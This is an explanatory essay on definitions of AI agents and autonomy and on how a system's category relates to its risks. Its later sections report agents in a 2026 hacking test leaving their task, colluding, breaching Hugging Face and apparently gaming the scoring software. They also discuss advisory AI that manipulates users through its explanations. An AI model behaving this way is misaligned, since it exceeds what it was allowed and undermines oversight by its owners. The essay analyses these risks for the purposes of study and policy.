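Lassiter and Bent's own definition, the capacity to operate without external guidance, is the most favourable to their statement. Even Audel has had some guidance. The owner of a Headlong agent gives it a name and a personality at the start, and Laude has adjusted how much Audel may modify itself. If any guidance rules out full autonomy, it is hard to see how a system that people build and maintain could qualify. But if the definition excludes only guidance during a task, Audel's repair already meets it.

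## How do companies and governments use these words?

AI companies agree that an agent must have some autonomy, but they agree on little else. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared leading firms' definitions on seven features in its brief *Lost in Definition*. Autonomy was the only feature all the firms required. They differed on whether an agent also needs a language model, a memory, or the ability to plan, learn from feedback, perceive its surroundings, or work with other systems and people.

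OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents in one line, quoted by Lassiter and Bent, as systems that accomplish tasks on the user's behalf. The rest of the guide rules out fixed workflows, which could meet that definition, by requiring an agent to use a language model to control the workflow, choose tools as it goes, and recognise when the work is complete. The guide also excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. OpenAI's use of the term is therefore closer to Anthropic's than their one-line definitions suggest.

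The guide's examples use "agent" more loosely. In one code sample, the agent's task is to name the capital of the United States, which a plain chatbot could do. In OpenAI's programming kit, "agent" is the name of a building block that developers can use even for jobs that don't need an agent. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* gives a different definition, in which an agent plans, decides and acts independently within guardrails that humans set.

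Anthropic uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs the process, and "agentic systems" as a broader term that includes fixed workflows. Its *Building Effective AI Agents* also describes an agent as "a smart digital assistant that can work independently", whereas other companies use "assistant" to mean the opposite of an agent.

*AI agents vs. AI assistants*, by IBM staff writers Hu, Downie and Finio, says that an assistant needs a prompt for every action, while an agent can continue by itself after the first one. It compares the two to a film star's assistant, who books restaurants on request, and a film star's agent, who looks for work day and night. That comparison suggests a continuously operating system, but an agent that needs one prompt to start could equally be task-bounded. The article is also inconsistent about tools, since it describes assistants in one passage as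 able to use the tools their developers gave them and in another as using no external tools.

These definitions classify some systems differently:

| System | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Not an agent | Not an agent | Assistant |
| Fixed workflow that writes a weekly report | Agent by the one-line definition, but not by the full criteria | Agentic system, but not an agent | Not an agent, because it does not design its own workflow |
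| Coding agent that asks before every action | Agent, if it still counts as independent | Agent | Unclear, because it plans like an agent but seeks approval like an assistant |
| Coding agent with auto-approval | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Hu and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of an assistant, while *The AI Agent Index* lists it among 30 prominent agents. Both may have been right, because IBM last updated its page in February 2025 and the Index describes products at the end of that year, after ChatGPT had gained more agentic features. Sources disagree more clearly about customer-service chatbots. According to CSIS, the consultancy McKinsey describes them as a rudimentary version of AI agents, whereas OpenAI and IBM do not count chatbots as agents.

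Such differences make it hard to know how many organisations use agents. Raji and Bashir cite a figure from the consultancy KPMG that 42% of organisations had deployed agents by the third quarter of 2025, up from 11% in the first. CSIS cites a survey in which 35% of organisations had begun to use agentic AI. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but even identical questions would give unreliable answers if one respondent counted a customer-service chatbot as an agent and another did not.

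### Agent washing

"Agent washing" means selling an ordinary chatbot, script or fixed workflow as an agent. Many people in the industry say it is common, but there is only poor evidence of how common it is.

The best-known estimate comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company, which said in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were genuine. Gartner sells advice to companies choosing software, so it benefits when buyers find the market confusing. The number also depends on how Gartner defines agentic AI, and would be much higher if the definition included customer-service chatbots.

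In a talk that IT Revolution published, a speaker claimed that most so-called agents are old workflow software that marketers had called copilots a year earlier and chatbots the year before that. This claim, too, came from someone advising companies, in this case on how to get more value from real agents.

Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the word "agent", but they have not measured the extent of agent washing either. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) collected 102 products marketed as agents. Companies advertised them for operating other software, creating things such as slides and websites, and providing research or recommendations. The researchers recorded these claims without testing them. They note that some self-described agents may not fully have any of the properties that researchers expect, such as acting on an environment or working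 in several steps.

The Index cannot be used to estimate how common agent washing is either. Its team started with 95 candidates and ended with 30, but a product could be excluded for being too specialised, too little known or too hard to set up, and the team combined some related products into one entry. To measure agent washing, researchers could take a random sample of products sold as agents and test whether a model chooses the steps and whether the product can carry them out.

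Companies can also understate what a product can do. CSIS warns that vendors avoid scrutiny when they market a powerful tool-using system as a simple assistant. A buyer who checks only products with "agent" in the name would miss such systems.

### What users expect

Shome and colleagues also studied how well people could use two products that were clearly agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. They watched 31 people over video calls. The participants were mostly frequent chatbot users, but none had used an agent before. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They had 20 minutes for each task, described their thoughts as they worked, and were then interviewed.

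Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well, as the researchers had expected, having chosen tasks that were simple and doable. But the researchers found five kinds of difficulty:

- The agents did not behave as people expected.
- They assumed that people trusted them, for example with passwords.
- They did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
- They produced too much information to follow.
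- They were poor at recognising their own limits and mistakes.

The first difficulty made people hesitate before sending a prompt, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Some typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very detailed prompts to keep the agent on task.

Some people also misunderstood their own role. When Operator prompted them to "take over" and sign in to a slide-making website, they thought they had to make the slides themselves. One participant complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me".

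Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, so many users did not realise that anything had failed, and some blamed their computer or their own mistakes. Users may therefore not know that they should intervene, even when they can.

Participants could not tell from the label "agent" which product would suit a task. Operator averaged 89 out of 100 for usability in planning a holiday, compared with 78 for Manus. For making slides, Manus averaged 91 and Operator 70. Only about ten people rated each product on each task, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

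The study doesn't show that the word "agent" caused the confusion. Every participant used an agent, so there was no chatbot group for comparison. The same software might have confused people just as much under another name. Researchers could test this by giving the same product to two groups, calling it an assistant for one and an agent for the other, and asking both what they expect it to do without permission. All the participants were beginners, so experience would probably reduce some of the difficulties.

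### What developers document

Buyers who distrust labels can consult the documentation, but it often doesn't explain how people can supervise the product. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, looking for 45 pieces of information about each in public sources and correspondence with developers.

To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and change something outside the conversation. It also had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which ranks autonomy by the user's role. The levels varied by type of product:

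- *Chat products* mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, waiting for the user after each set of actions.
- *Browser agents* operate at levels 4 and 5, with few opportunities to intervene once they have started.
- *Business platforms* operate at levels 1 and 2 while a person designs an agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is in service.

HubSpot's Breeze Agents show how human involvement can change between setup and use on business platforms. A person sets up an agent by filling in a template and deciding which actions need approval. Approval is required by default. Once in service, the agent can start automatically when the company's data changes and work in the background without approval. In six of the 30 products, an event such as a new email can start work with no human involvement in the task. Some of these agents may therefore be continuously operating systems, even though their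 makers do not sell them as "always-on".

| What Staufer and colleagues found in the documentation | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation, but no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Detailed records of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 |
| Summaries of the reasoning, without detailed records of tool use | 6 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
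| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

The four agents with no documented way to stop them were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a manager can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which may discourage the manager from acting when one agent behaves oddly.

Developers disclose even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight safety entries for each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. According to the Index's website, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous products. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's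 risks also depend on its tools, memory and permissions.

These figures measure disclosure, and an agent may have an undocumented stop button. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. The figures also predate the always-on products of 2026.

### What the official texts say

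The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "AI system" but not "agent". Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition usually covers all three kinds of system, since a suggestion tool produces recommendations and the other two make decisions.

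The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems depend mainly on what a system is for. A tool that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, even if a person makes every hiring decision, while an agent that books holidays by itself generally isn't. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The oversight must also be in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, so greater autonomy can increase what Article 14 requires, though it doesn't affect whether the Article applies.

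Singapore released its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir describe it as apparently the only formal framework of its kind and report that neither the EU nor the United States had one. The framework gives a working definition of an agent but acknowledges that there is no consensus on the definition. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance and to decide at which points a person must approve its actions.

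*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a separate document by researchers, describes "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If an agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep oversight of the whole chain. However, a good record justifies less approval only for similar work. For example, correctly filing a thousand messages is little evidence that an agent should be allowed to delete them.

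The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Like the EU's AI Act, it describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, then launched an initiative on agent standards covering, for example, how an agent proves its identity and how agents from different companies work together. Such standards are voluntary, but they can let a website identify which agent is contacting it and on whose behalf, whatever the developer calls the product.

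The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that finds its own route to a distant ship is semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship.

A weapon's class affects who must review it. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some autonomous ones, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles. All these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

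A weapon is still autonomous under the directive if an operator is watching and can override it, but an agent would be rated lower on Feng and colleagues' scale if its user could take over. A company and a military buyer could therefore both call a system "autonomous" and disagree about whether anyone is supervising it.

### Does the vagueness do harm?

The directive covers weapons, but armed forces also use AI to plan operations and analyse intelligence. CSIS is concerned about the wording of contracts for these systems. If a contract asks for "agentic capabilities" without further detail, one vendor could supply little more than a chatbot and another a system that acts on its own, and both could claim to have met the requirement. The buyer could not easily compare the two, and testers would not know which tests to apply. CSIS also describes a planning assistant that gradually changes how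 military staff work, reduces debate about the options, and leaves it unclear whether an officer or the software is responsible for a bad decision.

These cases are plausible but hypothetical. CSIS does not document a purchase that went wrong because of the word "agentic", so its argument shows how vagueness could do harm but not how often it does.

CSIS recommends that defence agencies classify systems by their place in an organisation. Vendors would supply "agent capability sheets", and systems with more autonomy and access to critical systems would face harder tests. The classification has six parts, which could also apply to the system that keeps a software project's components up to date:

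| What CSIS would record | Possible answer for the component system |
|---|---|
| Its position in the workflow | It chooses and applies updates |
| The authority it has | It may merge small updates, but major ones need approval |
| How it works with people and other systems | It works alone and refers major upgrades to a developer |
| Who is responsible when it acts | The head of the software team |
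| How earlier design and workflow choices affect its output | Its tests and limits date from when the team set it up |
| Which human routines it changes | Developers no longer review small updates |

This table is far more useful to a buyer than the word "agentic". But it has no entry for how long a system runs without human input. The row on earlier choices covers only how those choices influence the system's output. A buyer would need to add the running time, along with what can activate the system and how to stop it.

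There is also a good case for broad definitions, because companies can design products to fall just outside narrow ones. If a rule covered only systems that act without approval, a developer could add an approval button that users press by reflex. If it covered only products sold as agents, a vendor could change the name. The EU's definition is harder to avoid, because making a system ask permission more often or run for less time is not enough to exclude it.

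Broad categories have the disadvantage of grouping systems that need different treatment. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a single risk tier can contain both a model that predicts crime and an assistant that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first. The two systems differ in how well anyone can explain their decisions, how bias enters them, and who is accountable.

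A review of highly cited research on public administration found that imprecise use of "AI" can mislead experts. Of the papers reviewed, 31% used one kind of system to motivate the research but studied another, and 41% drew more general conclusions than the system they studied supported. The review covered "AI" in academic papers, not "agentic" in contracts, but officials who rely on such papers could repeat the mistakes.

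Rystrøm and colleagues propose putting two systems in different classes only when the difference between them affects a public value such as accountability or non-discrimination. This gives five classes: systems with hand-written rules, learned models that people can inspect, learned models that people cannot inspect, general-purpose models, and agentic systems. An agency could use a broad definition to decide which systems it must examine, and a more detailed classification to decide what each one needs.

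CSIS's proposal already works partly this way. It would apply to every new defence programme that involves planning, acting or tool use, so a vendor could not avoid it by calling a product an assistant. But the capability sheet, like an autonomy certificate, would need updating if the buyer later turned on automatic approval.

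## Does a system's category predict its risks?

Researchers argued about this question before language models could use tools, mostly with far more powerful systems in mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four "castes" of AI that might greatly exceed human abilities. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on them, summarises the four. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* acts by itself in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A *tool* does not pursue goals.

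| Bostrom's caste | Closest kind of system | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Suggestion tool | An oracle might have goals of its own and pursue them through its answers |
| Genie | Task-bounded agent | A genie's single command could take decades to carry out |
| Sovereign | Continuously operating system | A standing goal can be narrow, and its owner can cancel it |
| Tool | None in particular | A system without goals could still run continuously |

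The term "tool" fits worst because it describes how a system works internally, while the three categories are based on how a system is deployed. The reading group's guide describes a hypothetical "autonomous tool" that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into accurate popular books, without trying to bring about any particular outcome. It would be both a tool and a continuously operating system.

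Whether the inbox system counts as a sovereign depends on the definition. The guide includes ordinary systems, such as an AI that works in an office. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes sovereigns as acting on their own goals, which would exclude a system whose owner wrote its standing goal. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* distinguishes only between sovereigns and task-directed systems, and counts both oracles and genies as task-directed.

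Bostrom saw no obvious way to rank the castes by safety. A genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, and owners who have to confine a genie very tightly might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. But people could misuse even an oracle that works perfectly. Each caste could also do much of what the others do. An oracle, for example, might answer with a plan that somebody then carries out, and a genie told to run a company well for ten years would have nearly the same mandate as a sovereign.

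A genie could describe what it is about to do and let its owner object, but the guide points out that the description has to leave out most of the details. If the genie misunderstands what its owner values, it won't know which details to mention.

### Would advice alone be safer?

The best-known case for tools is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the institute, a nonprofit that worried about dangerous AI. He thought it assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and he gave Google Maps as an example of a tool instead. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

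Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first, both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. In the second, the agent carries out the action, while the tool explains its calculation to a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought a tool might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to trick its user into accepting the answer, because it is not instructed to maximise anything in the world.

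His argument depends on three premises:

- Programmers can separate the calculation from its execution and leave the execution out.
- The program selects its explanation to inform the user, and not to produce a result.
- The user understands the explanation well enough to reject a bad plan.

Language models support the first premise, because a harness can receive a model's proposals without executing them. But this separation between proposing and executing also makes it easy to convert a tool into an agent.

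Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool might have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work from fixed data or use a few safe actions, and that people could drop particular review steps once experience had shown that they worked. This resembles the "graduated autonomy" in the Singapore Consensus. It is a sensible way to extend trust, but a tool that gains enough permissions this way becomes an agent.

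Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), disputed the second and third premises. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A more powerful system might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, but no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted, so the user would have to take the advice on trust.

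Designers could require the tool to give explanations that people understand. It would then have to model its user and choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs. If it scored explanations by their outcomes, a false explanation that led the user to a good result would score higher than a true one that the user ignored. This undermines the second premise, because the tool would be choosing its words to produce a result.

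Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software works as a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. People notice software that makes suggestions because they deal with it directly. This shows that tools are not the default, but they could still be safer. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the right design, and he had not worked out exactly what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions.

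The engineer Eric Drexler offered a partial answer to the problem of manipulation. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes two ways of optimising advice. A system could do either of the following:

- choose the message *m* that maximises E[result | the system sends *m*]
- report E[result | the client chooses *x*] for every option *x*

Here E means the expected value. Suppose a medical system uses the first method and favours one treatment. It could improve its score by exaggerating the dangers of the alternatives, so that the doctor chooses the treatment it favours. A system that uses the second method forecasts the patient's recovery under each treatment and would not improve its score by exaggerating.

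Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems with misleadingly appealing messages. A company that trains a model on users' ratings is closer to the first method, because a rating depends on how the user reacts to the message. The second method also does not address the third premise, since a doctor may not be able to tell whether an honest forecast is correct.

People can understand some suggestions much better than others. A programmer can read three proposed lines of code and run the tests, but may have no practical way to check a proposed redesign of the whole project. The programmer could then adopt a serious mistake even though the system never acted.

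### Services with limits

Drexler's main proposal limits the task rather than the form of the output. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that perform particular tasks, including developing new services, rather than one agent with its own goals. Sotala (2020) quotes a summary that describes a service as giving bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a great deal about engineering, history and science.

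Some agents also count as services, such as those that learn by trial and error in separate episodes, so both suggestion tools and task-bounded agents can be services. The inbox system is harder to classify because, although each run may be short and use few resources, its memory and timers connect the runs, and the series has no planned end.

The case for the safety of services rests on several claims. A system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals, as the translator does. A group of services need not behave like a single agent with a single goal. Developers can enforce limits on each service, such as by restricting its resources and information. Services can also supply nearly everything people want, so people have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Drexler lists several remaining risks, including that services could help malicious people or make it easier to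 build dangerous agents, and he says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already challenged the last of these claims in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents are worth more commercially than tools, because a trading program that waits for a person's approval will lose money to one that doesn't. He also argued that agents may become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, what to compute next and how to improve their own training.

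Gwern argues that people will build agents even if tools are safer, which leaves open whether tools are safer. Karnofsky had earlier responded to a simpler version of this argument, that teams would build agents to gain power before their rivals. He saw this as a reason for security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

The strength of the commercial pressure depends on how much oversight costs. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a daily check on a system that does countless tasks would cost little, while understanding its every internal decision would be very slow. Even a modest cost could matter if the oversight mainly prevents rare disasters, because a company that skipped the checks would do better than its competitors in most years, until a disaster happened.

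Events since then partly support both sides. Language models acquired very general abilities while producing only text, so a system did not have to start as an agent to become generally capable. But companies soon gave the models tools and ran them in loops, as Gwern would have expected. Current use also still resembles Drexler's picture, because customers mostly use these agents for limited tasks.

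### An AI that only predicts

Taking away a system's ability to act may not make it safe if it still has goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) would remove the goals as well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they identify three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, so a highly intelligent system could be safe if it lacked goals and had very few affordances.

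They call their proposed system "Scientist AI". It has two parts:

1. A world model generates possible explanations for what people have observed and assigns a probability to each.
2. An inference machine uses the weighted explanations to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*.

The inference machine keeps no memory between questions. According to the world model, each question has one correct probability, and training pushes the system towards it. A system that had really learned to give that number could not choose a different answer to influence somebody. Its forecasts could still affect events, as when a prediction changes how people vote. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen if the system didn't exist.

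Today's suggestion tools do not meet this standard. Bengio and colleagues do not consider a model goal-directed if it has only learned the patterns of human text. But developers usually train models further to follow instructions and earn people's approval, which typically gives the models goals. A coding assistant that can only propose changes has few affordances, but its model may be just as goal-directed as the one in a coding agent.

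The proposal's weakest technical premise is that training will get close enough to the one correct probability. A real neural network only approximates it, and the errors leave some of the freedom that the design tries to remove. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to reduce the errors. The proposal also depends on how people use the system. Someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, and have other software act on the answers. The combination would be an agent, even if the predictor had no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that people could use accurate answers to do harm directly.

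They propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks a question, answer or action if the estimated probability of harm is above a set threshold. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. They also say technical measures are not enough without laws and international agreements.

The right threshold depends on how long the guarded system runs. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes actions that each have half that chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is

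1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

after *n* actions. This is about 0.5% for an agent that stops after ten actions and 39% for one that takes 1,000. A continuously operating system would need a much stricter threshold, or a limit on its total risk, to be as safe as an agent with one short task.

### Should developers stop short of full autonomy?

A less demanding position is that people may build agents if they keep some control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose systems at the top of their five-level scale, which can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, grouped the benefits and risks under 14 values, and considered how each would change as people gave up more control.

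They found that privacy, safety and security risks grow with autonomy. For efficiency and relevance, the benefits grow along with the risks. Problems with accuracy start in the underlying model, but more autonomy makes them worse, because one mistake can lead to others. An agent might also take several steps that are each harmless but cause harm in combination.

They draw the line at agents that write and run new code, partly for security reasons. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code and runs it may create a security hole that nobody foresaw.

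Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. Their argument depends on three premises: risk rises as people give up control, full autonomy adds little that a partly autonomous system couldn't provide, and the control people keep works. The first is plausible if everything else stays the same, because the same model with the same tools can do more damage without a person checking it. But they describe what could go wrong and do not measure how often it does.

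Some people reject the second premise. Mitchell and colleagues report the view that fully autonomous systems could help researchers understand human intelligence or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, but they answer that even a very advanced AI should remain under some human control. Feng and colleagues raise a more practical exception. If information is too complicated for users to follow, their involvement could introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided. Feng and colleagues still think the risks of their highest level of autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

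The third premise is the most vulnerable. As Feng and colleagues' example of money-making agents showed, an approval step adds little safety if the user approves readily. If people approve a fraction *q* of an agent's harmful requests, then

risk with approval = *q* × risk without approval,

assuming that the agent makes the same requests either way. Participants in Yan's experiment approved between 40% and 67% of out-of-scope requests, depending on the arrangement. If people approved harmful requests as readily, asking them would prevent only 33% to 60% of the harm. Many of those out-of-scope requests were fairly harmless, so the real figure could be much better.

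Feng and colleagues worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. If that happened, *q* would depend partly on the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is strong evidence for keeping people involved in such decisions. But the computers only supplied information, which makes them closer to a suggestion tool than to an autonomous agent. The danger came from how people might have acted on that information, and they avoided a mistake because they could check it against a second source.

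### Agents that left their tasks

An incident in July 2026 raises doubts about whether a bounded task makes an agent safe. OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills went outside the scope of their task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR each published a report on the incident in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

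The agents had a bounded assignment, and METR found no sign that they had adopted an unrelated goal. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked. This looks like a subgoal that grew out of the assignment, as in specification gaming. A task with a definite end can still lead an agent to do things that its owner never authorised.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that agents went beyond their scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for those conditions is plausibly between about 4% and 14%. Neither result gives a rate for everyday work. A test of hacking skills encourages agents to break into computers, and an agent that sorts invoices may rarely have a similar incentive.

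Still, both findings show that "task-bounded" describes an agent's assignment and does not guarantee its behaviour. They count most directly against the premise that developers can enforce a service's limits. Drexler could reply that an agent that escapes its limits was never a service in his sense. That is a fair reading of his definition, but it means that people need to know whether an agent's limits hold, not just what its instructions say, to tell whether it is a service.

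The findings are consistent with the case for tools, because the systems involved could take actions. But the findings don't show that continuously operating systems are more dangerous than task-bounded agents, since the agents that exceeded their scope had tasks with an end.

In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, however, regular checks on a system's health combined high autonomy with very low risk. This shows that autonomy is a poor guide to risk when systems do different jobs. An agent that checks a server every five minutes for years may be far safer than one that gets a single task and the password to a company's bank account. The finding doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, since even a health check might become riskier with less supervision.

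### What predicts harm better than the category?

For ordinary mistakes, a rough estimate of the expected harm is

*n* × *p* × *s* × *h*,

where *n* is the number of actions, *p* is the chance that an action is wrong or out of scope, *s* is the chance that it gets past the permissions and checks, and *h* is the average harm if it does.

Suppose a monitoring system checks a server every five minutes for 30 days, or 8,640 times. If one check in 1,000 produces a false alarm that wastes a minute of somebody's time, the expected loss is about nine minutes. Now suppose an agent has the single task of moving a database, with a 1% chance of destroying records that would take 1,000 hours to replace. The expected loss is ten hours, nearly 70 times as much, although the agent acts once and then stops.

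The category affects two of the four quantities. A continuously operating system usually takes more actions, and a person is less likely to catch each mistake. But differences in the harm per action can easily outweigh both, as the next table illustrates.

| System | Kind | What it may do | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends a drug dose | Suggestion tool | Nothing without a doctor | Perhaps not, once the patient has taken the drug |
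| Agent that moves a database | Task-bounded agent | Copy and delete records | Only if there is a good backup |
| Server monitor | Continuously operating system | Read measurements and send alerts | Yes, by ignoring a false alarm |

*Permissions* limit the damage that any mistake can do, and they are usually the easiest thing for an owner to change. If the server monitor could also restart machines, a false alarm might interrupt a company's business, even though the system's category would be the same. A buyer therefore needs to know which accounts and tools a system can reach, directly or through another program.

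*Reversibility* determines how useful a late check is. If people can restore a deleted message for 30 days, reviewing an inbox system's deletions once a week will catch most mistakes in time. The same review would come too late to stop an email that has already gone to a customer. An owner could let an agent do reversible work without approval and require approval for the rest, which would also give people fewer requests to read.

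Greater capability can reduce risk or increase it. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it moves a database, but if it goes beyond its task, it can do more damage and may get past restrictions that would have stopped a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this risk, such as restricting an AI's knowledge to one field, reducing the range of actions it can take, or making sure that it can plan only over a short period. Limiting how far ahead an AI can plan is different from giving it a short task, because an agent can make elaborate plans to finish a short task.

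*Reliability in keeping to scope* is separate from skill. An agent might complete 95% of its tasks and go out of scope in 8%, including some that it completed. A benchmark that records only whether the agent finished would not reveal this. Evaluators therefore have to examine what the agent did along the way, as the UK institute did when it counted out-of-scope runs.

The formula is much less useful for the catastrophes that worry Bengio and colleagues. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a highly capable AI escapes human control, and multiplying an unknown probability by an enormous harm gives no usable answer. They appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. This is a stronger reason for avoiding whole categories of system, but it depends on how capable the AI is, so it gives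 little reason to avoid a server monitor.

The formula can also mislead when many agents run at once, because it gives only an average. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 8% chance of going out of scope, about 96 would do so, and the number would almost never reach 150. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents took part after communicating with one another. Owners who run many copies of an agent should therefore plan for a large share of them failing together.

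Establishing scope reliability also takes many test runs. To be 95% confident that an agent goes out of scope in fewer than one run in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent runs, all within scope. The result would hold only for similar tasks, and the evaluator might have to start again after a change of model or tools. An owner can remove a permission without knowing how often the system goes out of scope. An inbox system that has no way to delete messages cannot delete the wrong one, unless it can get around the restriction.
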